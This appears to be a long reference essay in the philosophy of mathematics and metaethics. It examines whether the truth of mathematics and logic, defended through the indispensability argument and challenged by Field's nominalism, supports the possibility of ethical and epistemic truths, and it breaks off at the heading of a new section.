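# Can mathematical and logical truths support the possibility of epistemic and ethical truths?

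## What would it mean for mathematics and logic to make room for ethical truth?

Metaethics is the study of what ethical claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know that they are. One of its oldest disputes concerns a comparison with mathematics. Many people doubt that there are ethical truths because nobody can see or measure wrongness, and because wrongness does not seem to be a property of matter, as mass and charge are. Most of these people readily accept that there are infinitely many prime numbers, though nobody has observed this either and prime numbers have no mass or location. Some philosophers infer that the doubt about ethics assumes too narrow a view of what can be true. They often say the same of doubt about epistemic truths, which are truths about what people have good reason to believe.

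In its simplest form the argument has five steps:

1. Scientists have discovered truths about the world.
2. Their theories rely on mathematics and logic, so some claims of mathematics and logic are true as well.
3. People do not find these truths by observation, and the truths are not about physical things.
4. So a claim can be true even though nobody could observe that it is, and even though it is not about physical things.
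5. So ethical and epistemic truths are possible.

The argument uses a counterexample to refute the principle that every truth is either something observation could establish or something about physical things. One truth outside both classes is enough. The conclusion that ethical truths are possible can only mean that this particular principle does not rule them out. Someone could apply the same five steps to angels, which are also neither physical nor observable, but the result would not be evidence that angels exist.

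Philosophers dispute the premises too. Nominalists, who hold that there are no abstract objects such as numbers and sets, deny that scientists' reliance on mathematics shows that it is true. Hartry Field, as Clarke-Doane explains in *Moral Epistemology* (2014), treats today's physical theories as convenient shorthand for better ones that would involve no commitment to mathematics. Some realists, meanwhile, hold that mathematics is about the physical world. Franklin (2021), in *‘Let no-one ignorant of geometry…’*, describes an Aristotelian view on which mathematicians study properties that physical things have, such as ratio and symmetry. Franklin's example is the puzzle of Königsberg, whose seven bridges connected two islands and two river banks. The citizens noticed that they could not walk over every bridge exactly once, and Euler proved that nobody could. A walker who enters a piece of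 land and leaves it uses two bridges, so only the land where the walk starts or ends can have an odd number of them, and in Königsberg all four pieces did. Euler proved this by reasoning, but the result is about bridges. If all mathematics is like this, the counterexample shows that people can know some truths by reflection, but not that any truths are about something other than physical things.

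### Possibility, parity, entailment

Philosophers draw conclusions of different strength from the comparison between mathematics and ethics. The weakest is that one general objection to the possibility of ethical truth fails. Franklin argues that ethical knowledge, if there is any, seems to come from pure thought, but so does mathematical knowledge. This "cannot in itself tell against the objectivity of ethics".

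A stronger conclusion is parity, the view that ethics and mathematics are equally well placed after all objections are considered. Refuting one objection does not establish parity, because another may apply only to ethics. The best-known candidate comes from Gilbert Harman, who argued in 1977 that scientists use mathematical principles to explain observations but never seem to need moral ones. The five-step argument's ground for accepting mathematics is that science relies on it, and if Harman is right, that ground does not extend to ethics. A defender of parity must either show that science relies on ethical claims after all or find support for mathematics that does not depend on science. Clarke-Doane's 2014 paper takes a somewhat different route, arguing that basic mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident or provable than basic moral ones, and that the argument from science itself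 faces difficulties.

The strongest conclusion would be that anyone who accepts mathematical truths must, to be consistent, accept ethical truths too. That would hold if ethical truths followed from mathematical ones, or if every good reason for believing in mathematical truths were equally a reason for believing in ethical ones. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, explains that this would also threaten naturalism. Naturalists, as people often use the word, believe in the world that science describes but not in moral facts. Yet that world is "up to its ears in mathematics". The physicist Sean Carroll, for example, holds that, fundamentally, there is just a vector rotating in an abstract mathematical space. If nobody can coherently accept the mathematics and reject the morality, this kind of naturalism is incoherent. Clarke-Doane thinks that one can accept mathematical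 truths without being committed to ethical ones, because practical questions need a single answer in a way that mathematical questions do not.

### One sentence, several positions

The positions in this debate are easier to keep apart with an example. Take the sentence "It is wrong to torture people for fun."

Realists about a domain hold that some of its claims, taken at face value, are true independently of what anyone thinks or says. A realist about ethics will typically say that the sentence about torture means what it seems to mean, that it is true, and that it would remain true even if everyone came to approve of such torture. A realist about arithmetic takes the same view of "7 is prime". Anti-realists about a domain can reject realism about it in several ways.

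Error theorists agree that the sentence tries to state a fact, but they think the facts it needs do not exist. Harvard's lecture handout *Mackie’s Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018) compares wrongness on this view with phlogiston, a substance that flammable materials were once thought to release when they burned. Phlogiston does not exist, so nothing contains it. The handout also corrects two common misreadings. Error theorists need not call every moral sentence false, since "It is not the case that torture is wrong" is true if there is no wrongness. Nor do they hold that everything is permitted, since on their view permissibility does not exist either.

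Expressivists deny that the sentence describes a fact. They hold that a speaker who utters it expresses an attitude or a plan, something closer to "Boo to torture!" Relativists offer a different anti-realist reading, that torture for fun conflicts with a particular set of moral standards. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout on *Mackie's "Moral Skepticism"* (2019) describes a standing difficulty for expressivists. Moral sentences also appear inside longer ones, such as "I wonder whether lying is wrong", and someone who wonders this is not booing lying.

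Deflationism is a view about the word "true", not about ethics. Deflationists hold that "It is true that torture for fun is wrong" adds nothing to "Torture for fun is wrong", so anyone willing to assert the second sentence, including an expressivist, may also assert the first. Whether this makes ethical truth as easy to come by as mathematical truth depends on which deflationism one adopts. Relaxed realists reach a similar position by a different argument. They hold that there are ethical truths, but that these need no special objects or properties in the world to make them true. Hilary Putnam defended a view of this sort about both mathematics and ethics. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *Ethics without Ontology*, he argues that mathematical claims are true even though they don't describe a class of objects hidden behind the physical world, so we have no reason to ask for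 such objects in ethics.

Clarke-Doane distinguishes objectivity from realism. A domain is objective if each of its questions has only one right answer. According to Euclid's parallel postulate, exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a point off that line. This holds in flat geometry but fails in curved geometries, and pure mathematicians accept all of these geometries. A realist can say that the claims of each are true independently of us and still deny that the bare question "Is the postulate true?" has one answer. Realism without objectivity is therefore at least coherent. The question about torture is objective if, when one person answers yes and another no, only one of them can be right.

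A claim is a priori if people can know it without relying on observation as evidence. Ethics mixes a priori and empirical claims, as Clarke-Doane's 2014 paper illustrates. We need observation to learn that David hit a friend, but apparently not to learn that any act of hitting a friend is wrong. Nobody designs a crucial experiment to find that out, just as nobody designs one to find out that 2 is prime.

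Normative claims are about what people ought, or have reason, to do or believe. They include ethical claims, which concern reasons for action, and epistemic claims, which concern reasons for belief. If a drowning woman will die unless you save her, that is a reason to save her, and the existence of dinosaur bones is a reason to believe that dinosaurs once roamed the earth. Cosker-Rowland (2016) uses these examples in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments* and takes both reasons to be categorical, meaning that they apply to a person whatever that person wants. A logical claim, by contrast, is about what follows from what, and on its face it is not about what anyone ought to do or believe. In the five-step argument, epistemic truths are among the things that need defending, while other arguments, above all Terence Cuneo's, take them as secure and use them to defend ethics.

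### Looking for companions

Philosophers have compared ethics with mathematics since Plato, who likened knowledge of the Good to knowledge of geometry. His *Republic* recommends mathematics as training for rulers because it accustoms the mind to realities that only thought can reach. Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher of the early eighteenth century, wrote that a rational man who denies that one should save an innocent life when one can is like a man who understands geometry and denies that a square is double a triangle of equal base and height. In 1903 G. E. Moore compared ethical mistakes to errors in addition, and said the only difference is that it is far harder to persuade people that they have made an ethical one. J. L. Mackie turned the comparison into a challenge in 1977. In 2004 Putnam wrote that the arguments for anti-realism in ethics are "virtually identical" with those in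 the philosophy of mathematics, and that philosophers who resist them about mathematics often give in to them about ethics. Clarke-Doane points out that Putnam did not argue for this likeness.

Mackie's challenge came out of the argument from queerness, which has two premises. The first is that moral values, if they existed, would be objectively prescriptive. A good thing would have "to-be-pursuedness" in its nature, so that anyone acquainted with it would seek it. The second is that nothing in the world is like that. Such values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and we would need an equally peculiar faculty to detect them. Most philosophers therefore read Mackie as an error theorist, though *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* defends the view that Mackie accepted moral values and thought them subjective. On either reading, Mackie saw that an opponent's best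 move was "to look for companions in guilt", meaning respectable things that are just as queer. Mackie even supplied a list of candidates from the eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price, which includes number, necessity and causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price*, Price had held that people know some substantial necessary truths by reflection, and that no empirical method could establish them.

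Mackie's phrase became the name of a family of arguments. Cowie and Rowland's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on these arguments begins with a simple example. Suppose somebody argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so widely and stubbornly about morality. People also disagree stubbornly about the age of the earth, which scientists put at about 4.5 billion years and young-earth creationists at about 6,000, but neither side concludes that the earth has no age. So stubborn disagreement does not by itself show that there are no facts.

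An argument of this form needs two premises. The first is the parity claim, which Cowie and Rowland call the companionship claim: the objection to ethics also applies to the companion. This concerns a single objection, so it falls well short of parity between the domains overall. The second is that giving up the companion would do too much damage. Colour shows how the parity claim can fail. In the 1980s and 1990s several philosophers defended ethics by pointing out that colours depend on human sensibility, but there are still right and wrong answers about the colour of a rose. Critics replied that colours do not require anyone to do anything, so an objection to ethics based on its normativity does not apply to colour. Cowie (2018), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, notes that how much damage giving up the companion would do is a matter of degree. An objection that would also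 destroy all knowledge of the external world is harder to accept than one with a merely surprising consequence.

The five-step argument fits this pattern. The objection is that ethical claims are neither observable nor physical, and the parity claim is that mathematical and logical claims are no different. Anyone who gives up mathematics and logic must also give up the scientific theories that rely on them. This is why nominalists matter so much to the debate. If Field's programme succeeded, a person could keep the science without accepting mathematical truths, and would lose much less by giving up mathematics as a companion to ethics.

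### Analogy, entailment and absorption

In *Companions in guilt*, Lillehammer sorts these arguments by how they link ethics to a companion domain. Arguments by analogy, such as the five-step argument, rest on a troubling feature that the two domains share. In arguments by entailment, claims in the companion domain imply ethical claims. In arguments by absorption, ethics is part of the companion domain.

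A shared feature proves little on its own. Lillehammer imagines someone who believes in "girds", silvery birds with gills that weigh about 500 grams. It does not help this person's case that some vegetables weigh 500 grams, that fish are silvery, or even that fish have gills, because gills are puzzling in an animal that spends its whole life in the air but not in a fish. An analogy works only if the shared feature is puzzling in both cases. The analogy between mathematics and ethics is open to this worry. Perhaps it is unproblematic for numbers to have no physical nature, since numbers don't require us to do anything, but puzzling for a demand on our conduct to have none.

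Analogies with logic can still help defend ethics. Renford Bambrough argued in 1979 that the sceptic's complaints about ethics apply to logic too. Reasoning runs out at some point in both, and nobody can justify basic ethical claims or basic rules of inference without circularity. Lillehammer accepts that anyone who thought these features were peculiar to ethics should reconsider. The more such parallels there are, the fewer differences remain that could discredit ethics. But logic might have a feature that ethics lacks, such as being indispensable to rational thought, which would make its standing more secure whatever else the two share.

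Arguments by entailment could establish more, because a sound one would establish actual ethical truths. Putnam argued that ordinary scientific practice presupposes values. If that is right, anybody who accepts the practice has already accepted some value claims. But those claims may be few and very general. Lillehammer asks what else one would need to get from them to the ethical claims people care about, and whether those additions would rest on anything better than convention.

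Absorption is the rarest of these strategies. Russ Shafer-Landau argues that ethical questions have right answers that natural science does not supply, because ethics is a branch of philosophy and philosophical questions have such answers. Lillehammer replies that a discipline can be credible without every branch of it being credible. Newton's alchemy may have been a kind of science, like the rest of his work, but that does not make alchemy any more credible.

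### The same premise, read both ways

Suppose that the parity claim is right, and that the argument for moral scepticism works against mathematics as well. A defender of ethics reasons like this:

1. If the argument for moral scepticism is sound, mathematical scepticism is true.
2. Mathematical scepticism is not true.
3. So the argument for moral scepticism is not sound.

A determined sceptic keeps the first line and changes the second:

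1. If the argument for moral scepticism is sound, mathematical scepticism is true.
2. The argument for moral scepticism is sound.
3. So mathematical scepticism is true.

Logicians call the defender's pattern modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; so not P) and the sceptic's modus ponens (if P then Q; P; so Q), though Cowie and Rowland use the labels the other way round. Both patterns are valid, and both start from the premise that anyone who accepts the sceptical argument must also accept mathematical scepticism. Whether to accept both or reject the sceptical argument depends on how confident a person is about each beforehand. Someone certain of the shared premise can be no more confident in the sceptical argument than in mathematical scepticism. A person who gives mathematical scepticism a 2% chance must therefore give the sceptical argument 2% at most, while one who gives the argument 60% must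 think mathematical scepticism more likely than not. Some philosophers do reason as the sceptic does, at least when the comparison is with epistemic truths. Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer have both accepted an error theory about reasons for belief rather than give up their error theory about morality.

Cowie and Rowland state the conditional more briefly, as "If moral scepticism, then mathematical scepticism", and the defender they describe concludes that moral scepticism is false. An analogy cannot support that conclusion, because refuting one argument for moral scepticism does not refute the others, some of which may not apply to mathematics.

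Cowie's *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* raises a further difficulty, a tension between the two premises when the companion is epistemic. Cosker-Rowland lays it out as a dilemma. If we believe in the companion for a special reason that does not extend to ethics, that reason supports only the companion, and ethics is as suspect as before. If there is no special reason, the companion is redundant. Cosker-Rowland answers that a reason to believe and a reason to act are the same relation between different things, so once we accept some reasons, accepting others adds nothing new in kind.

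This answer does not transfer easily to mathematics, because a prime number and a moral demand are not two cases of one relation. In the five-step argument, they have in common only that neither is observable and neither is physical. The special reason is clearly science's reliance on mathematics. Someone who wants parity from the mathematical comparison therefore has to face the dilemma directly. The possibility conclusion escapes it, because one counterexample refutes a universal principle, whatever our reasons for accepting the counterexample and whether or not those reasons help ethics.

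Even a successful companions argument does not identify the faulty premise in the argument it defeats, as Cowie and Rowland observe. Suppose that some companion defeats the argument from queerness. Either moral values need not be objectively prescriptive, or the world does contain objectively prescriptive things, and a person could accept the defeat without knowing which. Ethics would be more modest than Mackie supposed in the first case, while in the second he would have described it correctly but been wrong about the world. The five-step argument is more informative because it does identify a false principle, but it does not explain why the principle is false. Perhaps there are abstract objects for truths to be about, as Platonists believe, or perhaps, as Putnam held, a claim can be true without any special objects. Those explanations suggest quite different pictures of what an ethical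 truth would be, and the argument does not establish which is right.

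## Does science commit us to mathematical and logical truths?

The five-step argument works only if science supports the truth of some mathematics and logic. For mathematics, the usual defence is the indispensability argument, which W. V. Quine put forward in loose versions from the early 1950s and Hilary Putnam stated more precisely in 1971. Paseau and Baker, in *Indispensability*, find it striking that the argument places the justification of mathematics outside mathematics. On this view, Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's mid-1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem justifies belief in the theorem only because science uses the axioms and rules behind the proof.

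### From physics to numbers

Quine never set out the argument in full. Russell Marcus's reconstruction, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indispensability Argument in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, runs roughly as follows:

1. We should believe the theory that best accounts for our sense experience.
2. Anyone who believes a theory should believe in the objects to which the theory commits them.
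3. A theory commits its believers to the objects that its quantifiers range over.
4. The quantifiers of the theory that best accounts for our sense experience range over mathematical objects.
5. So we should believe that mathematical objects exist.

Our best science is the theory that best accounts for our experience. Quine denied that philosophers have any standpoint outside science from which to overrule it. That is a strong doctrine, given that people once thought Newtonian mechanics was definitively true and it turned out to be partly false. Paseau and Baker adopt a weaker doctrine, that if scientists cannot do science well without assuming abstract objects, we have a very strong, though not conclusive, reason to believe in them.

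Physicists also talk about infinitely long wires, and economists about perfectly rational consumers, without believing that such things exist. One might hope to treat numbers the same way. Quine dismissed this as double-talk. Putnam, following Quine, wrote of "the intellectual dishonesty of denying the existence of what one daily presupposes". In 2012, however, Putnam backed away from the conclusion that mathematical objects exist and suggested that he had never endorsed it.

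To find a theory's commitments, Quine rewrites it in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "is identical to" and quantifiers such as "every" and "there is". He then asks what objects must exist for the rewritten theory to be true. "The tooth fairy does not exist" seems to describe a fairy who lacks existence. Rewritten, it becomes "It is not the case that there is something that is the tooth fairy", which can be true in a world without fairies. According to Coulomb's law, the force between two charged particles is F = k|q₁q₂|/r², where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between the particles and k is a constant. In first-order logic this becomes something like "For any two charged particles, there is a function that takes their charges, their distance and k to the force between them". By contrast with the tooth fairy, then, whoever believes Coulomb's law must believe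 in functions, even though physicists use the law to study particles and functions have no effect on particles.

Quine argued that experiments on particles can be evidence for functions because evidence supports or undermines a theory as a whole, a view called confirmation holism. A hypothesis rarely implies an observation by itself. In 1919 Arthur Eddington tested Einstein's theory of gravity by photographing stars near the sun during an eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would deflect their light twice as much as Newton's theory predicted. Predicting where the stars would appear in the photographs also required assumptions about telescopes, heat and the stars' actual positions. If such a prediction fails, we learn only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. If it succeeds, the holist concludes that the evidence supports everything used to make the prediction,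 including the mathematics.

Mark Colyvan's wording of the argument, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (1998), has become the standard one. The first premise is that we ought to have "ontological commitment" to everything indispensable to our best scientific theories, and to nothing else. To have ontological commitment to something is to accept that it exists. The second premise is that "Mathematical entities are indispensable to our best scientific theories". Colyvan concludes that we ought to have ontological commitment to mathematical entities.

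Jeffrey Ketland objects, in *Other Formulations of the Quine-Putnam Indispensability Argument*, that Quine and Putnam had a simpler argument in mind. Theories full of mathematics are inconsistent with nominalism, and our best theories are full of mathematics, so anyone who accepts those theories must reject nominalism. Colyvan starts from a claim about what we ought to believe, but the five-step argument is meant to establish, among other things, that there can be truths of that kind. Ketland's version contains no "ought", so even someone who doubts that there are epistemic truths can use it.

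Colyvan counts objects as dispensable only if there is an attractive theory without them, which means, among other things, a simple one that explains well. Being able to remove the mathematics isn't enough, because a theorem by the logician William Craig lets us replace a theory with another that has all the same consequences about physical things and mentions nothing else. The replacement may need infinitely many axioms, and nobody would want to do physics with it.

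### Two apples and three oranges

In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Hartry Field tried to find such theories. Field thinks that "There is a natural number larger than 100" could be true only if there were numbers, and that there are none. He therefore considers the sentence false, though true in the story of mathematics, much as it is true in Dickens's story that Oliver Twist lived in London. Field then has to explain why a false story is so useful to physicists.

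Counting is the easiest case. Suppose that a bowl contains exactly two apples and exactly three oranges. With A for "is an apple in the bowl", we can write the claim about the apples like this:

∃x∃y(Ax ∧ Ay ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Az → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

In English, there are apples x and y in the bowl, x is not y, and any apple in the bowl is either x or y. The formula contains no numeral, and its variables need to range only over fruit. The claim about the oranges works the same way, with three variables instead of two.

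Now we can show that the bowl contains exactly five pieces of fruit, assuming it holds nothing else. Call the apples a and b, and the oranges c, d and e. The apples differ from each other, the oranges differ from one another, and no apple is an orange, so all five are different. Every piece of fruit in the bowl is one of them. Most people would use arithmetic instead: the number of apples is 2, the number of oranges is 3, and 2 + 3 = 5. This is quicker, but the conclusion about the fruit follows from the facts about the fruit without it.

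Quine himself, with Nelson Goodman, tried to rewrite mathematics along these lines in 1947. Paseau and Baker explain that Quine gave up and somewhat reluctantly accepted mathematical objects because the method did not extend far beyond simple sums. Each formula replaces a single sum, so no formula of this kind expresses the general law that m + n = n + m for all numbers, let alone a law relating continuously varying quantities.

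Field generalised the shortcut. A mathematical theory S is conservative if, whenever a number-free theory N together with S proves a number-free claim A, N alone proves A. Equivalently, S is consistent with every consistent number-free theory. To see why, suppose that N and S together proved A although N alone did not. Then N and not-A would be consistent, but adding S would produce a contradiction.

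The idea has some appeal apart from nominalism. Field remarks that if standard mathematics implied that the Paris Commune was defeated, nearly everyone would conclude that the mathematics needed revision. "Good mathematics is conservative", he writes. Good physics differs because adding a theory of electrons to what we already know about observable things gives us new predictions about them, and the success of those predictions is evidence for electrons. On Field's view, mathematics only helps us derive what our other claims already implied, so successful predictions made with it are no evidence that it is true.

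Field also gave a proof that standard set theory is conservative. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Nominalism* explains, he started from any collection of objects that satisfies a number-free theory and showed how to add sets to it, without changing what was there, until it also satisfies the set theory.

But conservativeness helps only if there is a number-free theory, and physicists state their theories with numbers. Field therefore rewrote Newton's theory of gravitation without them. The usual version assigns four coordinates to each point of spacetime, and further numbers for mass density and gravitational potential. Field's version instead uses relations among the points, such as one point lying between two others, or one pair of points being as far apart as another pair. These relations are enough to express ratios. To state that z is twice as far from x as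 y is, we can write that some point w lies between x and z, is as far from x as from z, and is as far from x as y is. Field treats mass density and gravitational potential with similar relations.

Field then proved a representation theorem, which shows that we can assign numbers to spacetime points so that the numerical relations exactly mirror the physical ones. Different units give different but equally good assignments. A physicist can therefore translate facts about spacetime into numbers, calculate, and translate the result back without error. Field thinks the number-free theory explains physical events better in one respect, because it appeals to physical things and not to their relations to numbers. The theory requires belief in infinitely many spacetime points and in regions made up of them. Field counts these as physical objects, but some nominalists might find them nearly as hard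 to accept as numbers.

### Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem

Newton's theory is no longer our best theory of gravity, so Field's success with it is a proof of concept. *The Intrinsic Structure of Quantum Mechanics (2018)* credits him with partial success. In 1982 David Malament argued that quantum mechanics would be hard to rewrite in the same way. The theory uses vectors in an abstract space to represent possible states of a physical system. Field could replace numbers with spacetime points because the points are actual, physical things. Without the vectors, quantum mechanics would apparently be about the possible states themselves, most of which are never actual, and a nominalist should find these as suspect as the vectors. Mark Balaguer has proposed that the theory's probabilities represent propensities, which are physical features of actual systems. Otávio Bueno has criticised this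 proposal, and Balaguer concedes that it does not cover every theory that represents possible states by vectors.

Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr extended Field's approach to general relativity in 2012, and they expect it to work for quantum mechanics too once physicists agree on what the mathematics represents. The failure to do this so far does not show that it is impossible. But the indispensability argument concerns our best current theories, and the best version of quantum mechanics we have uses mathematics.

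Stewart Shapiro's 1983 objection concerns conservativeness itself. It uses Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic always leaves some of its own statements undecided (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). Field's replacement theory N does not mention numbers, but spacetime points are numerous and orderly enough to stand in for them. We can therefore write a sentence about points and regions that is true only if N is consistent. The original mathematical theory can prove this number-free sentence, but N cannot if it is consistent.

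Field (2000), in *conservative extensions of nominalistic theories*, replied that it depends on what one means by "adding" mathematics. N includes a rule that for any condition that some point meets, there is a region consisting of exactly the points that meet it. Adding set theory gives us new regions and new theorems about them if these conditions may use the vocabulary of set theory, but otherwise proves nothing new about spacetime. Field needs only the restricted kind of addition, though it gives him a slightly weaker representation theorem, which he considers adequate for all practical purposes. Ketland (2000), in *conservative extensions of nominalistic theories*, accepts the technical point but thinks the restriction begs the question, because a realist sees no reason to exclude set-theoretic conditions. He added that whether any of the lost theorems matters to physics was an open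 research problem.

Shapiro's objection shows that Field's theory is not a perfect substitute for the original, but it does little to show that experimenters need sets, because no physicist would test the sentence he used.

### Does experiment support mathematics?

Penelope Maddy argues that even if science cannot do without mathematics, this gives us no reason to think the mathematics true. She appeals to the practice of scientists, which Quine told philosophers to respect. Scientists do not believe equally in every part of a successful theory. In the late nineteenth century, chemists used atomic theory with great success while many of them doubted that atoms existed. Physicists who analyse water waves assume that the water is infinitely deep, and they use whatever mathematics works without treating its success as a sign that it is true. Set theorists do not look to physics when they argue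 about new axioms.

Mathematicians' attitude to evidence supports Maddy here. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By early 2022, computers had verified it up to about four billion billion. Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, holds that this does not justify believing it even for the next even number, and that only proof or intuition would. If mathematicians don't accept about two billion billion confirmed cases as grounds for believing a mathematical claim, they are unlikely to accept the success of an eclipse expedition as grounds for believing one.

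Elliott Sober argues that an observation supports a hypothesis by favouring it over a rival. Eddington's photographs could support Einstein's theory over Newton's because the two predicted different things. But both theories use the same basic arithmetic, so no photograph could favour arithmetic over a competitor. Colyvan notes that this takes away much of the appeal of the premise that we should believe in whatever is indispensable, though Sober points out that it is not an objection to the premise.

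These criticisms also bear on the third step of the five-step argument, which is that people do not find mathematical truths by observation. If Quine is right, observation does support mathematics, in the same indirect way that it supports the existence of electrons. Mathematics would then be no counterexample to the principle that every truth either could be established by observation or is about physical things. So anyone who uses confirmation holism to defend the second step undermines the third. If Maddy and Sober are right, the third step is safer, but the success of experiments no longer supports the second.

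Michael Resnik's version of the indispensability argument may avoid this problem, since it does not treat experiments as tests of mathematics. Resnik argues that to draw any conclusions, scientists must take a good deal of mathematics to be true. We are justified in using science to explain and predict, and the only way we know of using it is to draw such conclusions, so we are justified in taking the mathematics to be true. The argument would still hold if our best theories turned out to be false but useful. Its weak point is the claim that scientists must take the mathematics to be true, since they may only need to reason as if it were.

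### Using mathematics and taking it back

Joseph Melia defends that last possibility. People often say something and then withdraw part of it, as in "Everyone came to the party. Well, Anna didn't." Nobody accuses the speaker of contradiction, because the second remark corrects the first. Melia proposes that a nominalist can treat physics the same way, by stating the theory with all its mathematics and then adding that there are no mathematical objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this "weaseling-away view" as a form of nominalism separate from Field's. Melia need not rewrite any physics, and he can even concede that some facts about the physical world cannot be stated without mentioning numbers. Putnam's charge of dishonesty also does not obviously apply to someone who openly withdraws what they do not believe.

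One worry is that the same move would work on anything, so that a person could state all of modern physics and then take back the electrons. Melia answers that electrons make our account of the world simpler and explain what happens in it, while a number merely labels a physical amount. We can give the mass of a bag of flour as 2 kilograms or about 4.4 pounds, and the flour is the same either way. But Melia allows that if mathematical objects improved our theories in the way that electrons do, we would have the same kind of reason to believe in them.

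Alan Baker tried to supply such a case in 2005, in *Are there Genuine Mathematical Explanations of Physical Phenomena?* Some North American cicadas spend nearly all their lives underground and emerge together every 13 or 17 years, depending on the species. Both numbers are prime, and Baker wanted to know why. One proposal is that prime cycles help the insects avoid periodic predators. Cicadas with a 12-year cycle could meet predators with cycles of 2, 3, 4 or 6 years every time they emerged. Cicadas with a 13-year cycle would meet four-year predators at most once every 52 years. In general, cycles of m and n years coincide once every m × n years if m and n have no common factor greater than 1, and more often if they do. A prime number shares no such factor with any smaller number, so a prime cycle keeps meetings rare with predators that have shorter cycles.

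If the biology is right, a theorem about numbers seems to be part of why the insects live as they do. Baker and Colyvan conclude that we should believe in the objects mentioned in such explanations. A nominalist can reply that the number-free method of the apples and oranges is enough for any particular pair of cycles. We can lay 13-year periods end to end beside 4-year periods and find where they first line up, without supposing that numbers exist. But the theorem covers both kinds of cicada and every possible predator at once.

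Colyvan counts that generality as a virtue of the same kind that leads scientists to prefer one theory to another. But an electron explains a track in a detector by helping to produce it, whereas the number 13 has no causal effect on cicadas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender of Baker's argument still needs a rule for deciding which objects an explanation commits us to. The cicada example makes Melia's position harder to defend, but a nominalist who thinks we should believe only in things that have effects has little reason to concede.

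### How much mathematics does science need?

Even if the indispensability argument succeeds, it supports only the mathematics that science uses and perhaps whatever neatly completes it. Quine called the higher reaches of set theory "mathematical recreation", without "ontological rights". Colyvan suggests that we may also accept mathematics applied only within mathematics, so long as the chain of applications eventually ends in physical science.

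Logicians working in reverse mathematics have made the question of how much mathematics science needs fairly precise. They look for the weakest axioms that would prove a given theorem. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, describes how such results support Solomon Feferman's view that science needs only predicative mathematics. Roughly, this is mathematics in which a set of numbers exists only if we can define it without referring to the collection of all such sets. A great deal of nineteenth- and twentieth-century analysis, including many theorems that scientists use, can be done within it. Some very large spaces that physicists use may require more, though Feferman doubted that their size matters to the physics.

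Science seems to need only the mathematics of certain predicative systems, which encourages nominalists. In these systems, each set of numbers has a formula that defines it. Geoffrey Hellman therefore proposes to replace "n belongs to the set X" with "n meets the condition φ", which removes the reference to a set. He offers a separate nominalist treatment of the whole numbers themselves. On this view, an indispensability argument for mathematical objects could begin only with stronger mathematics.

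The five-step argument needs only one mathematical truth, so a restriction to predicative mathematics does not affect it. The restriction is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to show that ethics is on a par with mathematics as a whole. Mathematicians accept theorems of unapplied set theory on the same kind of grounds as theorems that engineers use. If those grounds are good, mathematics has support that does not come from science. If they are not, much of mathematics is as open to Harman's objection as ethics is, because scientists never need it.

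### Logic

Science relies on logic more deeply than on any branch of mathematics. Scientists use logic to derive a prediction from a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions, and to conclude that at least one of these is false when the prediction fails. Quine nevertheless held that no statement is immune to revision, not even a law of logic. In 1951 he mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, according to which either a statement or its negation is true. A scientist could conceivably revise one law while relying on the others, but it makes no sense to revise all of them at once, because no logic would be left for working out that a revision was necessary. Sober's point about testing also applies more strongly to logic, since rival theories almost always share their logic.

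Under Quine's test for existence, accepting a logical truth such as "If it is raining, it is raining" doesn't commit us to any logical objects. The standard indispensability argument is an argument that certain objects exist, so it has no direct counterpart for logic. Relying on logic could at most commit us to certain truths.

Science seems to commit us to logical truths because scientists need truths about what follows from what to test theories that may be false. Other scientific reasoning may only require following rules of inference, without believing any logical claims. For example, a chemist who reasons that all copper conducts electricity, that this wire is copper, and that the wire therefore conducts has made three claims about metal and none about logic. But physicists rejected Newton's theory partly because, with suitable auxiliary assumptions, it implies that the sun deflects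 starlight by half the amount Einstein predicted. The test is meaningful only if this claim about what the theory implies is correct, even though the theory itself is false. "Implies" must also mean more here than that the theory is not true while the prediction is false, since that holds for any false theory and any prediction.

Field needs such truths as well. Conservativeness is a claim about what does and does not follow from number-free theories. Logicians usually explain "A follows from N" by saying that A is true in every model of N, but models are sets, which Field does not believe exist. He therefore takes logical possibility as a basic notion and says that A follows from N if it is not logically possible for N to be true and A false. *Nominalism and the contingency of abstract objects (1992)* draws the corollary that a consistent theory is one whose axioms could all be true together.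 Since Field thinks that standard mathematics is consistent but false, he has to accept that there could have been numbers although there are none, and it is hard to imagine what could explain their absence.

A nominalist who achieved everything Field attempted would still accept truths about logical possibility. Nobody observes that two claims could not both be true, and such a truth need not be about physical things. So a defender of the five steps could use logic instead of mathematics as the counterexample.

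A precise account of logical consequence may require bringing some mathematics back. Georg Kreisel argued in 1967 that our informal idea of a logically valid sentence has a sharp boundary, at least for first-order logic. Every sentence derivable by the standard rules is valid in the informal sense, and every sentence valid in the informal sense is true in all set-theoretic models. By a theorem of Gödel's, every sentence true in all such models is derivable by the standard rules. So the same sentences are informally valid, derivable, and true in all models. But Gödel's theorem is itself mathematics, and Eastaugh notes that anyone who relies on it here must accept the existence of sets whose members no computer program could identify.

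Science's reliance on logic does not show that only one logic is correct. Constructive mathematicians reject the law of excluded middle and still prove many theorems. Relying on logic also leaves open whether truths about what follows from what hold independently of us. Perhaps people made them true by adopting rules for words such as "not" and "every", in which case they would give little support to realism about ethics.

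## Could mathematics and logic be true only by convention, or only conditionally?

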